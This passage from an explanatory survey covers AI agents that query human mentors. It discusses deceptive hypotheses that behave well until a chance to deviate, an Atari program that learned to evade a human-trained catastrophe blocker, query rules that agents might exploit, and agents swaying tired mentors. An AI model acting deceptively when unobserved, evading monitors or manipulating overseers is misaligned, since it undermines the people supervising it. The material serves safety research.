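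Christiano still thought that an attacker might exploit any remaining flaw in a hand-written prior. He preferred to make the learner good enough at reasoning to notice whatever an attacker could notice. Kosoy expected most flaws to affect the true and deceptive hypotheses about equally. Neither proved their case. The ratio depends on the shortest programs for a human mentor and for a successful deceiver, and nobody knows how to find either.

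#### Would deceptive models all strike at once?

Koen Holtman, another participant, described an extreme case in which an agent has ten billion equally weighted policies, each planning for a different goal. They all predict that the mentor will smash the agent with a hammer if it misbehaves, so they all prescribe good behavior until she is distracted. Then every policy except the true one prescribes killing her. With α = 10<sup>−4</sup>, the credible set has room for only 10,000 of the tied policies, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, and the agent almost certainly kills her. Its later queries to her return no action, so it eventually learns that her policy is to do nothing. With α = 10<sup>−11</sup>, the set includes all ten billion policies, and because the true one disagrees with the rest, the agent queries the mentor before acting.

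If all the deceptive models deviate at the same moment, one answer from the mentor refutes them all. If each deviated at a different moment, the agent might need almost ten billion queries. Cohen argued that deceptive models would tend to deviate at the same moments, because some decisions matter much more than others. Deviating at different moments would use up the mentor's time, but that would help only the other models, because each model is refuted when it deviates.

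Christiano replied that if there are a billion competent deceptive models and the operators will answer only a billion queries, the models should gain at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity to deviate. Cohen answered that the agent asks whenever a credible model deviates, rather than choosing in advance when to ask, so no model can gain by deviating while the true model stays in the set. He also thought operators should limit the percentage of steps with a query instead of the total number of queries.

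Evan Hubinger, who coined the term *inner alignment* for the problem of learned models with the wrong goals, asked why the deceptive models couldn't coordinate. Cohen said that they never interact, and that a model that ignored a common plan would benefit from it as much as one that followed it. Hubinger pointed out that the class also contains models that cooperate by construction, which could copy the true model until it left the credible set and then all deviate together. The fair-game argument covers that scenario, because with a small enough α the true model probably never leaves, but it doesn't establish how long the agent has to keep asking.

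Cohen's argument about incentives gives some reason to expect fewer queries than the worst case, but it applies only to models with goals. A program that follows the mentor until step 73,412 and then picks another action has no goal, but it still forces a query.

#### Overruling a small minority

Kosoy sketched a way to reduce the number of queries. Suppose there are two actions, the mentor is deterministic, the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most *m*, and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least *w*. The agent starts by discarding every hypothesis with a prior weight below *w*. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that support each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than *m*, or if every surviving hypothesis supports it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

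While much more than *m* of the weight survives, each query removes about half of it. Afterwards, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight *w* or more. The total is therefore of order

log(1/*m*) + *m*/*w*.

With *m* = 0.001 and *w* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, that is about 1,000 queries, compared with up to a million if the agent required unanimity. Christiano accepted this for deterministic mentors. For mentors who vary their choices, he expected something like (*m*/*w*)², which is also a million. He also gave "significant probability" to *m*/*w* being 2<sup>100</sup> or more.

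The reduction in queries depends on the assumption that a predictor containing no malign hypotheses is safe even if it follows the majority, which Kosoy wanted to see justified. The boiler model isn't malign, but with 2% of the weight, the majority would override it every time. Kosoy also noted that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

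### Doing without the true hypothesis

Some researchers have tried to weaken the realizability assumption instead of enlarging the class. They aim to allow more than the small errors and rare exceptions that some KWIK learners tolerate.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy helped to develop, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a plan by the worst distribution in the set. One of the sets has to contain the truth, but no hypothesis has to describe it exactly. In the knocking example, the boiler hypothesis might be that the pipes knock on 20% to 50% of mornings and that the valve is dangerous. The true rate of 30% is in this range, so the knocking never refutes the hypothesis and the agent stays away from the valve.

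A *partial theory* goes further and makes no prediction about some things. In the 2021 exchange, Kosoy hoped for hypotheses that model only the parts of reality the agent has the computing power to model. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this would work.

A vague hypothesis is harder to refute, even when it is false. For example, only seeing somebody open the valve could refute the theory that "the valve is dangerous, and anything else may happen." A class of such theories can contain one for each action nobody has tried, and the mentor then has to refute each one separately. Partial theories therefore help with the first side of the dilemma, but they can make the second side worse unless something limits which theories the agent takes seriously.

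The results so far concern reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves regret bounds for repeated choices among slot-machine arms, each with a set of possible distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a broader family of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Both papers measure regret against the reward the agent could guarantee if an adversary picked the worst distribution from the true set. Neither includes a mentor, so neither bounds the number of queries.

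### Computing a posterior over programs

No computer can calculate the posterior over all programs exactly, because some programs never produce their next prediction and no general method can identify them all. Limiting running time removes that obstacle, and Cohen and colleagues note that their imitator becomes computable if every model runs in linear time. Computing it would still be far from practical. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 bits, and a machine that ran a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to run each one once.

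Time limits also bring back the risk that the hypothesis class leaves out the truth. An imitator's computer only has to be powerful enough to contain a model of the mentor, but a planner needs a model of the world, which includes its own computer. Cohen suggests in the forum post that the agent can use a model of everything outside the computer, which counts as true as long as the computer's walls don't break. But even a room contains more detail than a computer inside it can simulate, so an exact model may be too slow to be in the class. Kosoy also pointed out that a malign hypothesis might do harm through the physical side effects of running it, which a guarantee about outputs doesn't cover.

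Cohen and Hutter say that protecting against events nobody can specify makes their agent intractable unless the class is very simple. They hope that better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning will help. Christiano argued that efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, while a cautious agent using Kosoy's rule might have to keep about *m*/*w* of them running. If that ratio is large, the agent will run out of computing power and also query the mentor more often than the mentor will tolerate.

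### Structure that could bring the numbers down

The travel-agency imitator could handle 531,441 models of its mentor because the models are modular. Each consists of twelve separate probabilities with three possible values each, so the program stored 36 numbers instead of half a million. This structure can also reduce queries. In a noise-free version, where each answer shows the correct values of the relevant features, the enumeration algorithm might have to eliminate 531,440 models one by one. A learner that treats the features separately has only 24 wrong values to eliminate, so it asks at most 24 times.

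The imitator's bound also improves if the designer runs twelve small imitators, one for each feature, and the agent asks whenever any of them does. With a 1% chance of losing the truth, *S* is about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> for the whole class. If the twelve imitators share that 1% between them, each has an *S* of about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is smaller by a factor of about 10<sup>18</sup> but still far too large for a run of 32,768 steps. This assumes that the mentor decides each feature independently. If she wants a Michelin star only when the restaurant has no local specialities, the truth is outside the smaller class.

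A designer can also exclude copiers by assuming that nearby situations carry similar risks. If the description of a situation leaves out the date, a model that satisfies this assumption can't predict that a familiar action will suddenly become fatal on step 73,412. However, the resulting bounds worsen quickly as the number of dimensions rises. The assumption also rules out models in which a boiler wears out after ten winters, unless the description includes the boiler's age.

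In a limited domain, the designer can supply much of the description in advance. Suppose a heating plant has twelve valves and each leads to one of eight known places. There are 8<sup>12</sup>, or about 69 billion, possible layouts, so identifying the true one takes 36 bits. If a query about a valve reveals where it leads, the agent needs at most twelve queries, and a blueprint could reduce that to none. Even without a blueprint, the agent never has to consider whether a valve will start leading somewhere else next March, because no layout in the class allows such a change. This restriction keeps the number of queries small, but it also leaves the agent unprepared if a plumber moves a pipe in March.

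## Approximating the rule with neural networks, and testing it

The worst-case rule needs a list of hypotheses and a weight for each, but training a neural network produces only one hypothesis, with no record of the others that would have fitted the data just as well. The exploding-bandit agent could weigh 1,024 hypotheses and the travel-agency imitator half a million, but nobody knows how to do this for the networks that control robots or write text. Developers therefore replace the credible set with a measure of uncertainty that is easier to compute.

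| Substitute | The agent asks when | The designer chooses | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | several networks trained for the same job propose different actions | how much disagreement to allow | no limit on harm or queries |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | the situation looks unlike the training data | how unusual a situation may be | no limit on harm; a rough query rate while situations resemble the training data |
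| Conformal prediction | more than one option passes a calibrated threshold | how often the right option may be missing | an average success rate for situations from the same source as the calibration data; no limit on queries |

### Networks that disagree

The members of an ensemble start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. They tend to agree near situations the mentor has demonstrated and to drift apart elsewhere. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used this to decide who controls a robot while it learns to imitate a mentor:

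1. Each network proposes an action, and the agent computes the mean and the variance of the proposals.
2. If the variance is above a threshold χ, the mentor acts (the doubt rule).
3. If the mean is too far from the action the mentor would take, the mentor acts (the discrepancy rule).
4. Otherwise the agent takes the mean action.
5. After each episode, the mentor's choices in all the situations join the training data, and the networks train again.

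Suppose five networks each output a proposed valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). In one situation the outputs are 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, with a variance of 0.0002. In another they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.034. If χ is 0.01, the doubt rule lets the agent act only in the first situation.

Under the discrepancy rule, the agent must see the mentor's choice before it can act. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which presents a successor method, describes the mentor as supplying an action at every time step. The full method therefore saves no queries during training, so an agent meant to free the mentor's time can use only the doubt rule.

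The doubt rule worked better than the discrepancy rule. On a simulated pendulum, Menda and colleagues set each rule so that the networks had control in the same share of all possible states. Those states were close to ones the mentor had demonstrated under the doubt rule, but scattered under the discrepancy rule. The scattering occurred because the networks and the mentor sometimes chose the same action by chance, even in dangerous states. On a simulated running robot, with five networks and 100 repetitions of each setting, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss in the joint score of learner and mentor. Adding the discrepancy rule always raised the joint score. However, the running robot has no states that count as catastrophic, so the score is only a stand-in for safety.

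The ensemble loses the assurance that the true model is in the set. The imitator's designer can calculate a limit on the chance that the true model ever drops out, but an ensemble has no similar limit, even if each network is an independent draw from the exact posterior. A hypothesis with 2% of the weight, like the boiler model, would be missing from a ten-network ensemble 82% of the time. Including it with 95% probability would take 149 networks. For a hypothesis with a weight of one in 20,000, the same probability would take about 60,000 networks, and the guardrail had to take a hypothesis of that weight into account in its 1,024-model example.

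Adding networks can make the variance rule less cautious. If nine networks output 1 and one outputs 0, the variance is 0.09 and the mentor acts. If 99 output 1 and one outputs 0, the variance is 0.0099, just under the threshold, and the agent opens the valve. A designer who wants pessimism should use the most pessimistic network's estimate instead of the variance.

Real networks aren't independent draws either, because they share a design and most of their data. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built an ensemble by giving one language model 20 differently worded prompts and counting how often it chose each option. In some scenarios, none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so the ensemble's estimated probability for that option was zero. Past a certain point, more help didn't improve the ensemble's success rate. If every member makes the same mistake in 5%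 of situations, even a thousand members will agree on the wrong action in those situations.

### Familiar situations that are dangerous

The doubt rule treats familiar situations as safe. Menda and colleagues justify this by assuming that a good mentor keeps a safe distance from danger, so dangerous states are rare in her demonstrations. They acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the task leads close to danger. For example, a feeding robot brings a fork to a patient's mouth in every episode, and its networks may all agree on how to do so without being precise enough.

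*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added an estimate of risk. The robot trains a second network to predict the probability that it will complete its task from the current state, with later success counting less. It asks for help if the ensemble's variance is high or if this probability is low. The human keeps control until the robot's proposals are close to her own and the risk is below its median.

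The designer sets a budget, such as 1%, and the algorithm picks thresholds that only the top 1% of past states exceed on each measure. The budget roughly determines how often the robot asks the mentor, but it doesn't limit the amount of harm, and it is the same in a dangerous building as in a safe one.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every method started from 30 demonstrations. The interactive methods then trained for another 10,000 steps.

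| Method | Success alone | Success with help available | Human actions per successful episode with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | | |
| SafeDAgger: asks when it predicts a large difference from the human | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger: the same, with longer interventions | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger: the human watches and decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 17.1 |
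| ThriftyDAgger without the risk estimate | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 9.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the ensemble | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 21.3 |

The two signals complement each other, but the best method also used the most human actions. The 1% budget covers only handovers, and each signal triggered them on about 1% of steps. The human also controlled the steps that followed, and so took 42% of the actions during training and 20% afterwards. These shares come only from successful episodes. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

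Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with 7.9 interventions under ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.0 interventions under LazyDAgger. A physical surgical robot using ThriftyDAgger routed a cable around pegs in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with human help. In the trials with help, the human took about 2% of the actions.

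The risk estimate measures failure to finish the task, so a jammed ring counts as much as an injury would. The robot also has to learn the estimate from its own failures, and it starts again after each one. Cohen and colleagues note that the experiments with EnsembleDAgger and its relatives all use environments that restart. An agent whose first failure is permanent would have to learn the estimate from simulation or from accidents that happened to others.

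### The agent that asked at the wall

An agent can also look for unfamiliar inputs directly. Deep SVDD, a widely used detector, trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere. A new observation's anomaly score is its distance from the centre, and the agent asks the mentor when the score is above a threshold. This resembles the distance check of Plaut and colleagues, except that Deep SVDD has to learn the distances that their proof assumes are perfect.

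The standard test case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent often runs past it to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralization* because the agent has learned to go right, a goal that matched the intended one in training but not afterwards.

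In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let such an agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels. Five of the query rules were based on how unsure the agent was about its next action. Under one of them, for example, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. Two others applied Deep SVDD to either the screen image or the agent's internal summary of it.

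Every rule did better than never asking. But under the rules based on the agent's own uncertainty, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and by then it had already made the mistake. It rarely asked when it met the coin at its new position in the middle of the level.

Late help can still raise the score in CoinRun because missing the coin isn't fatal. If the task were to close a boiler valve, queries made after the last chance to close it would be useless.

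A baseline that asked at random, with a fixed probability per step, clearly beat all five uncertainty rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because some random queries come early in the level, when the mentor can still steer the agent towards the coin. That advantage depends on the task. If a disaster depends on one action at one step, an agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has only a 10% chance of asking before that action.

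To find out how good a query rule could be, the researchers trained two rules on the test levels, which a real designer couldn't do. One used the screen as input and queried the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other used only the agent's internal summary and queried near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Both did far better than the ordinary rules, and better than the mentor playing alone. The difference in when they queried suggests that the agent's internal summary contains no information about the coin. In training, the agent could earn the reward just by going right, so it didn't need to represent the coin.

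How often the agent asked was another sign that it hadn't detected the change. The researchers set each threshold so that the agent would have asked on a given percentage of training steps, and it asked on almost exactly the same percentage of steps in the altered levels. If it had detected the change, it should have asked more often.

### Nineteen environments and no best rule

A result from one game may not hold in others. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of choosing a query rule in 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent masters an easier or different version of each task, with no access to the mentor during training. It then attempts the harder version with the mentor available.

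Without a mentor during training, the designer has to set thresholds by simulating the test. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak version of the agent and used the normal version as the mentor. They deducted a fraction of the average reward per step for each query, and scored each method by its total reward over a range of deductions.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Random querying was again among the strongest. Rules based on the agent's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. A rule trained directly on the test environment also substantially outperformed the best ordinary rule in ten, which suggests that the main weakness is the simplicity of the rules rather than badly chosen thresholds. On the robot-arm tasks, even the worst rule trained this way beat every ordinary rule. The ordinary rules came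 close to the rules trained this way in only three environments. In one of these, a grid world with deadly lava, danger and uncertainty happened to coincide.

The study supports the finding about the missing coin. In 15 of the 19 environments, trained query rules did better when given the raw observation than when given only the agent's internal state. An agent trained only to act alone apparently learns little about when it needs help.

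These results are better evidence about performance than about safety. The score combines reward with penalties for queries, so a rule under which the agent occasionally dies but rarely queries can score as well as one under which it never dies. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where the simulated test was a poor match for the real one, and a designer can't know in advance whether her environment would be one of these.

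### Keeping every option that passes

Conformal prediction starts from the errors a model makes on cases with known answers. It outputs a set of options, calibrated so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
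2. Beforehand, the designer collects *N* scenarios with known right answers and records the probability the model gave to each right answer.
3. The designer sets a threshold that all but a chosen share of those probabilities reach.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

Suppose *N* is 400 and the designer wants the right option in the set 85% of the time. The formula requires the threshold that 341 of the 400 right answers reach, say 12%. If a new scenario comes from the same source, its right answer is equally likely to take any rank among the 401, so the chance that it reaches the threshold is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. (This is an average over possible calibration sets. To be 99% sure that one particular set of 400 gives 85%, the designer has to aim for about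 89%.)

If somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the model might give the plastic bowl a probability of 55% and the metal one 30%. Both pass the threshold, so the robot asks. If the model gave the metal bowl 90%, the robot would put it in without asking.

For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and use the lowest probability that the right option received at any step. The guarantee then covers the entire task, even though each step depends on earlier ones.

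"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with an uncalibrated method tuned to the same rate of correct plans in simulation. The uncalibrated method adds options, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a set level.

| Task on a real robot | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
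| | uncalibrated set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | uncalibrated set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Calibration reduced the number of queries, but the robot still needed help on most steps and in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, the rate of correct plans reached the target but the rate of completed tasks fell short, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the plans were as good but the robot asked for help in 86% of scenarios, so using a weaker model leads to more requests for help but doesn't break the guarantee.

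This method has an advantage over the Bayesian rules because it does not require realizability. The success rate holds even if the language model is wrong about everything. However, the method assumes that future scenarios come from the same source as the calibration data and that the human always answers correctly.

The success rate is also an average. Suppose 5% of scenarios are dangerous, and the set never contains the right option in those. If the set contains it in 89.5% of the others, the overall rate is still 85% and the guarantee holds.

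Aiming for a much higher rate would take a lot of labelling. To be 99% sure that the right option is missing at most once in a million scenarios, a designer needs about 4.6 million labelled examples. Labelling them would take about 17,000 hours at the speed Ren and colleagues report for single-step tasks. The threshold would then be the lowest probability the model gave to any right answer. Many wrong options would probably pass it too, so the robot would ask for help very often.

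Calibration can also fail without the designer noticing when the robot moves. Suppose that in a new kitchen the model gives the right option less than 12% in 40% of scenarios. The success rate falls to 60%, but if the model rates the wrong options as highly as before, the robot won't ask for help more often. Only new labelled cases would reveal the problem. If the set contained the right option in just 30 of 50 cases from the new kitchen, instead of the expected 42 or 43, the designer would know that the threshold no longer fits.

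### Language models that act

Language models now also run software, send messages and delegate work to other models. Among newer benchmarks for such agents, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests when they ask a human for help, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests when they decline to act.

*EARS* (2026), which deals with systems where one model coordinates many others, cites a benchmark called ConfuseBench in which language models struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty. The cause determines what help is useful. If an instruction is ambiguous, the person who gave it can clarify it, but if a file is missing, asking her to clarify the instruction won't help. *EARS* therefore argues that an abstaining agent must report why it stopped and what the coordinator can do next.

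The same paper points out that in most abstention benchmarks, whether a question is answerable depends on a fixed context. An agent changes its context as it works. A request to tidy a folder may be clear at the start and become ambiguous at the tenth file, after the agent has deleted nine. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that an agent will stop in time.

### A test that reports harm and queries together

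A reviewer who has to judge a claim that an agent asks when it should can run the following test, preferably in a simulator.

1. **Define harm before the first run.** Record it with an instrument the agent can't influence, and don't reset the agent within a run.
2. **Choose four kinds of situation:** ones like the training data, ones with an obvious change, ones with a change that never affected reward in training (like the moved coin), and familiar ones with little room for error. Keep the last two kinds out of the data used to set thresholds.
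3. **Compare rules on the same random seeds.** Run the agent's own rule, an agent that always asks, one that never asks, and one that asks at random equally often.
4. **Find the last repairable step.** For each harmful run, rewind the simulator and give the mentor control from earlier and earlier steps until she avoids the harm. Any query after that step is too late.
5. **Report harm, queries and the steps the mentor controlled for all runs,** including the failures.
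6. **Vary the length.** Runs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps show whether queries become rarer and whether harm keeps accumulating.
7. **Let the agent train for reward with the query rule in place, then repeat the test.** An optimizer may learn to reach states that the rule wrongly treats as familiar, much as the silent teacher exploited its base policy.

The main table of such a report might look like this, with invented figures for 1,000 runs of 500 steps. In 120 of the runs, an agent acting alone does harm at one step.

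| Rule | Runs with harm | Queries per run | Dangerous runs where the agent asked in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 2 | 500 | 120 of 120 |
| Never ask | 120 | 0 | 0 of 120 |
| Ask at random on 4% of steps | 115 | 20 | 5 of 120 |
| Ensemble | 61 | 20 | 60 of 120 |

The ensemble rule performs far better than random querying with the same number of queries, so it does detect some danger. But it causes harm in 59 more runs than the mentor would, about 6% of all runs. A developer who reported only that the agent asked for help in most of the dangerous runs could be counting queries that came after the harm.

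The reviewer needs 299 independent test runs without harm to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per run is below 1%, and 2,995 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. Those conclusions apply only to the mix of situations the reviewer chose.

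## What the human mentor has to be able to do

The test in the last section counts a query as timely if the mentor could still have prevented the harm. Whether she prevents it depends on her, and the theorems assume she can do more than a busy or tired person usually can.

### Five assumptions

| The mentor | How this can fail | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|
| is always available | She is asleep when the agent asks | Cohen and Hutter's limit on unprecedented events |
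| answers before the moment passes | The pressure has risen by the time she replies | The limits of Plaut and colleagues on added risk |
| follows a fixed policy | She becomes more lenient during a shift | The limits of Plaut and colleagues, and Kosoy's |
| is safe in the situations the agent finds strange | She has never seen this fault either | Kosoy's regret bound; other results hold but allow the harm |
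| gets the same response from the world as the agent | Clients trust her and resent the agent | The imitator's limit on bad events over a whole run |

The first assumption matters most when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, which is when Cohen and Hutter's agent asks for help. If nobody answers, all the plans tie, including one that blows up the boiler. The designer has to supply a default, such as shutting the plant down, and the theorems don't show that the default is safe.

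The theorems also assume that time passes in steps and that nothing changes during a step until the mentor has chosen. Suppose the boiler pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.001 a second and the mentor takes two minutes to reply. By then the pressure is 0.12 higher than when she was asked. Under the local generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues, with *L* at 0.2, following her answer can add up to 2.4 percentage points of risk.

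Plaut and colleagues and Kosoy both assume that the mentor's policy depends only on the current situation. For Cohen and Hutter's agent and the cautious imitator, the policy can depend on the whole history, so the theory can cover a mentor who tires if the agent's hypotheses include a model of how she tires. But an imitator with a correct model of her will also copy how careless she gets when tired.

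The last assumption, fairness, can also fail because of the mentor herself. An engineer who runs the plant all day knows its state, but one whom the agent calls twice a day may have lost track of it. If that changes her decisions, Cohen and colleagues' comparison of the agent's run with the mentor's no longer holds. Their limit on queries still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on fairness.

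Safety in strange situations is the hardest of the five to check, because a representative test includes few strange situations, while an agent that asks well asks mostly about them. Suppose 1% of situations are strange, and the mentor chooses a fatal action in 1% of those and never in the others. A test on a representative sample of 1,000 situations would include about ten strange ones, and she would pass it 90% of the time. An agent that asked her about 100 strange situations a day would receive at least one fatal answer on 63% of days.

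### Acting and approving

In all these theorems the mentor chooses the action herself, but in many real systems she approves or rejects an action the agent has chosen. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may be trustworthy when choosing actions but not when approving them. Some failures are so complicated that nobody would cause them by accident, but that complexity may also keep a mentor from recognizing the steps that lead to one.

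Suppose the heating plant has twelve valves, each open or shut, and exactly one of the 4,096 combinations sends steam into an occupied room. A mentor who set the valves at random would choose it 0.02% of the time, and one who followed the usual routine would probably never choose it. If that combination also uses the least gas, an agent trying to save gas will propose it every time. A mentor who overlooks the danger in 30% of these proposals then allows harm 30% of the time, over 1,200 times as often as the mentor who sets the valves at random.

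The imitator is guaranteed to be at most twice as likely as the mentor to take any given action. If the mentor instead approves or rejects the agent's proposals, an action's probability is the chance that the agent proposes it times the chance that she accepts it, regardless of how rarely she would have thought of it herself.

A designer could try to apply the theorems to approval by treating "approve" and "refuse" as the mentor's two actions and the proposal as part of the situation. An imitator would then learn to approve as the mentor does, including in the 30% of cases in which she overlooks the danger. Kosoy's condition on the mentor would also become much harder to meet, because she would have to reject every fatal proposal that a search could turn up, whereas a mentor who acts herself only has to avoid taking fatal actions.

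Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, rely mainly on the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent asks the user by default before every file write and shell command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar default for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which works freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox but needs the user's permission for anything outside it.

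### Watching every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human blocking on three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched every frame while a program learned to play, and replaced any move that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. They defined the catastrophes themselves: moving the paddle too low in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on their decisions took over the blocking.

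The conditions were favourable because the researchers slowed the games down and chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. The human therefore needed no skill at the game. In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophe occurred. In Road Runner, deaths fell from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker failed after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earned the program more points than going on to the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, and the average death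 rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been. The human overseers' errors seem to have caused at least part of the failure.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe seen × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples to teach one very simple rule took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). The number of observations per example depends on how badly the program behaves. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Starting with a program that careful, the researchers would have needed about 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimate at least a year of watching.

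A mentor who only answers queries avoids most of this work. But as Saunders and colleagues note, the rule for when to query her must then not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

### Approval by habit

A coding agent's requests for permission can lead to two problems. People who get many harmless warnings tend to stop reading them (*alert fatigue*), and people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less (*automation complacency*).

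Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. To measure attention, someone has to plant a dangerous request and see who notices.

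Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to let the classifier replace manual approval by default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were working on projects that weren't theirs. Engineers may take more care with their own company's database. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes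 to production systems.

Frequent requests also lead people to give up the role altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do.

### A labour budget

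Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and asks its mentor about 1% of them. If each query takes two minutes of the mentor's time, the mentor will spend about 3.3 hours a day answering queries.

| Case | Queries a day | Mentor's time a day |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 1% of actions | 100 | 3.3 hours |
| Ten agents, 1% of actions | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| One agent, 1% of actions, a fifth of which need a specialist for half an hour | 100 | 12.7 hours |
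| One agent, 7.2% of actions | 720 | 24 hours |
| One agent, 25% of actions | 2,500 | 83 hours |

The 7.2% comes from an illustrative sample of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed the user's approval. The 25% is the share of steps on which Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm makes random spot checks, assuming a run of a million steps and situations described by two numbers each.

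Ten agents at 1% would need just over four people working eight hours a day with no breaks. Average workload also doesn't account for waiting time. If queries arrive at random over an eight-hour day and the agents work on other tasks while they wait, a mentor with one agent starts on a query after about 43 seconds on average. With two agents the average wait is five minutes, and with three the queue grows all day. The mentor may be answering too late long before the budget runs out.

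Suppose an agent sends its mentor 100 requests a day, and her attention fades as it did among Anthropic's testers. If she caught 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% among the last 50, she would catch 11% overall. If one request a day was dangerous, she would miss about six a week.

When a task is outside the mentor's expertise, she has to spend extra time consulting a specialist, or her answers won't be reliable. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the company's employees use Codex for tasks outside their job descriptions, and non-technical staff regularly use it for coding and other technical work. The person approving a command may therefore not have been able to write it. Querying the mentor less often doesn't solve this, because the remaining queries will tend to be the unfamiliar ones.

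### Could an agent gain by influencing its mentor?

An agent might phrase its questions so that the mentor gives the answer it wants, or wait to ask until she is tired. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how it chooses its actions.

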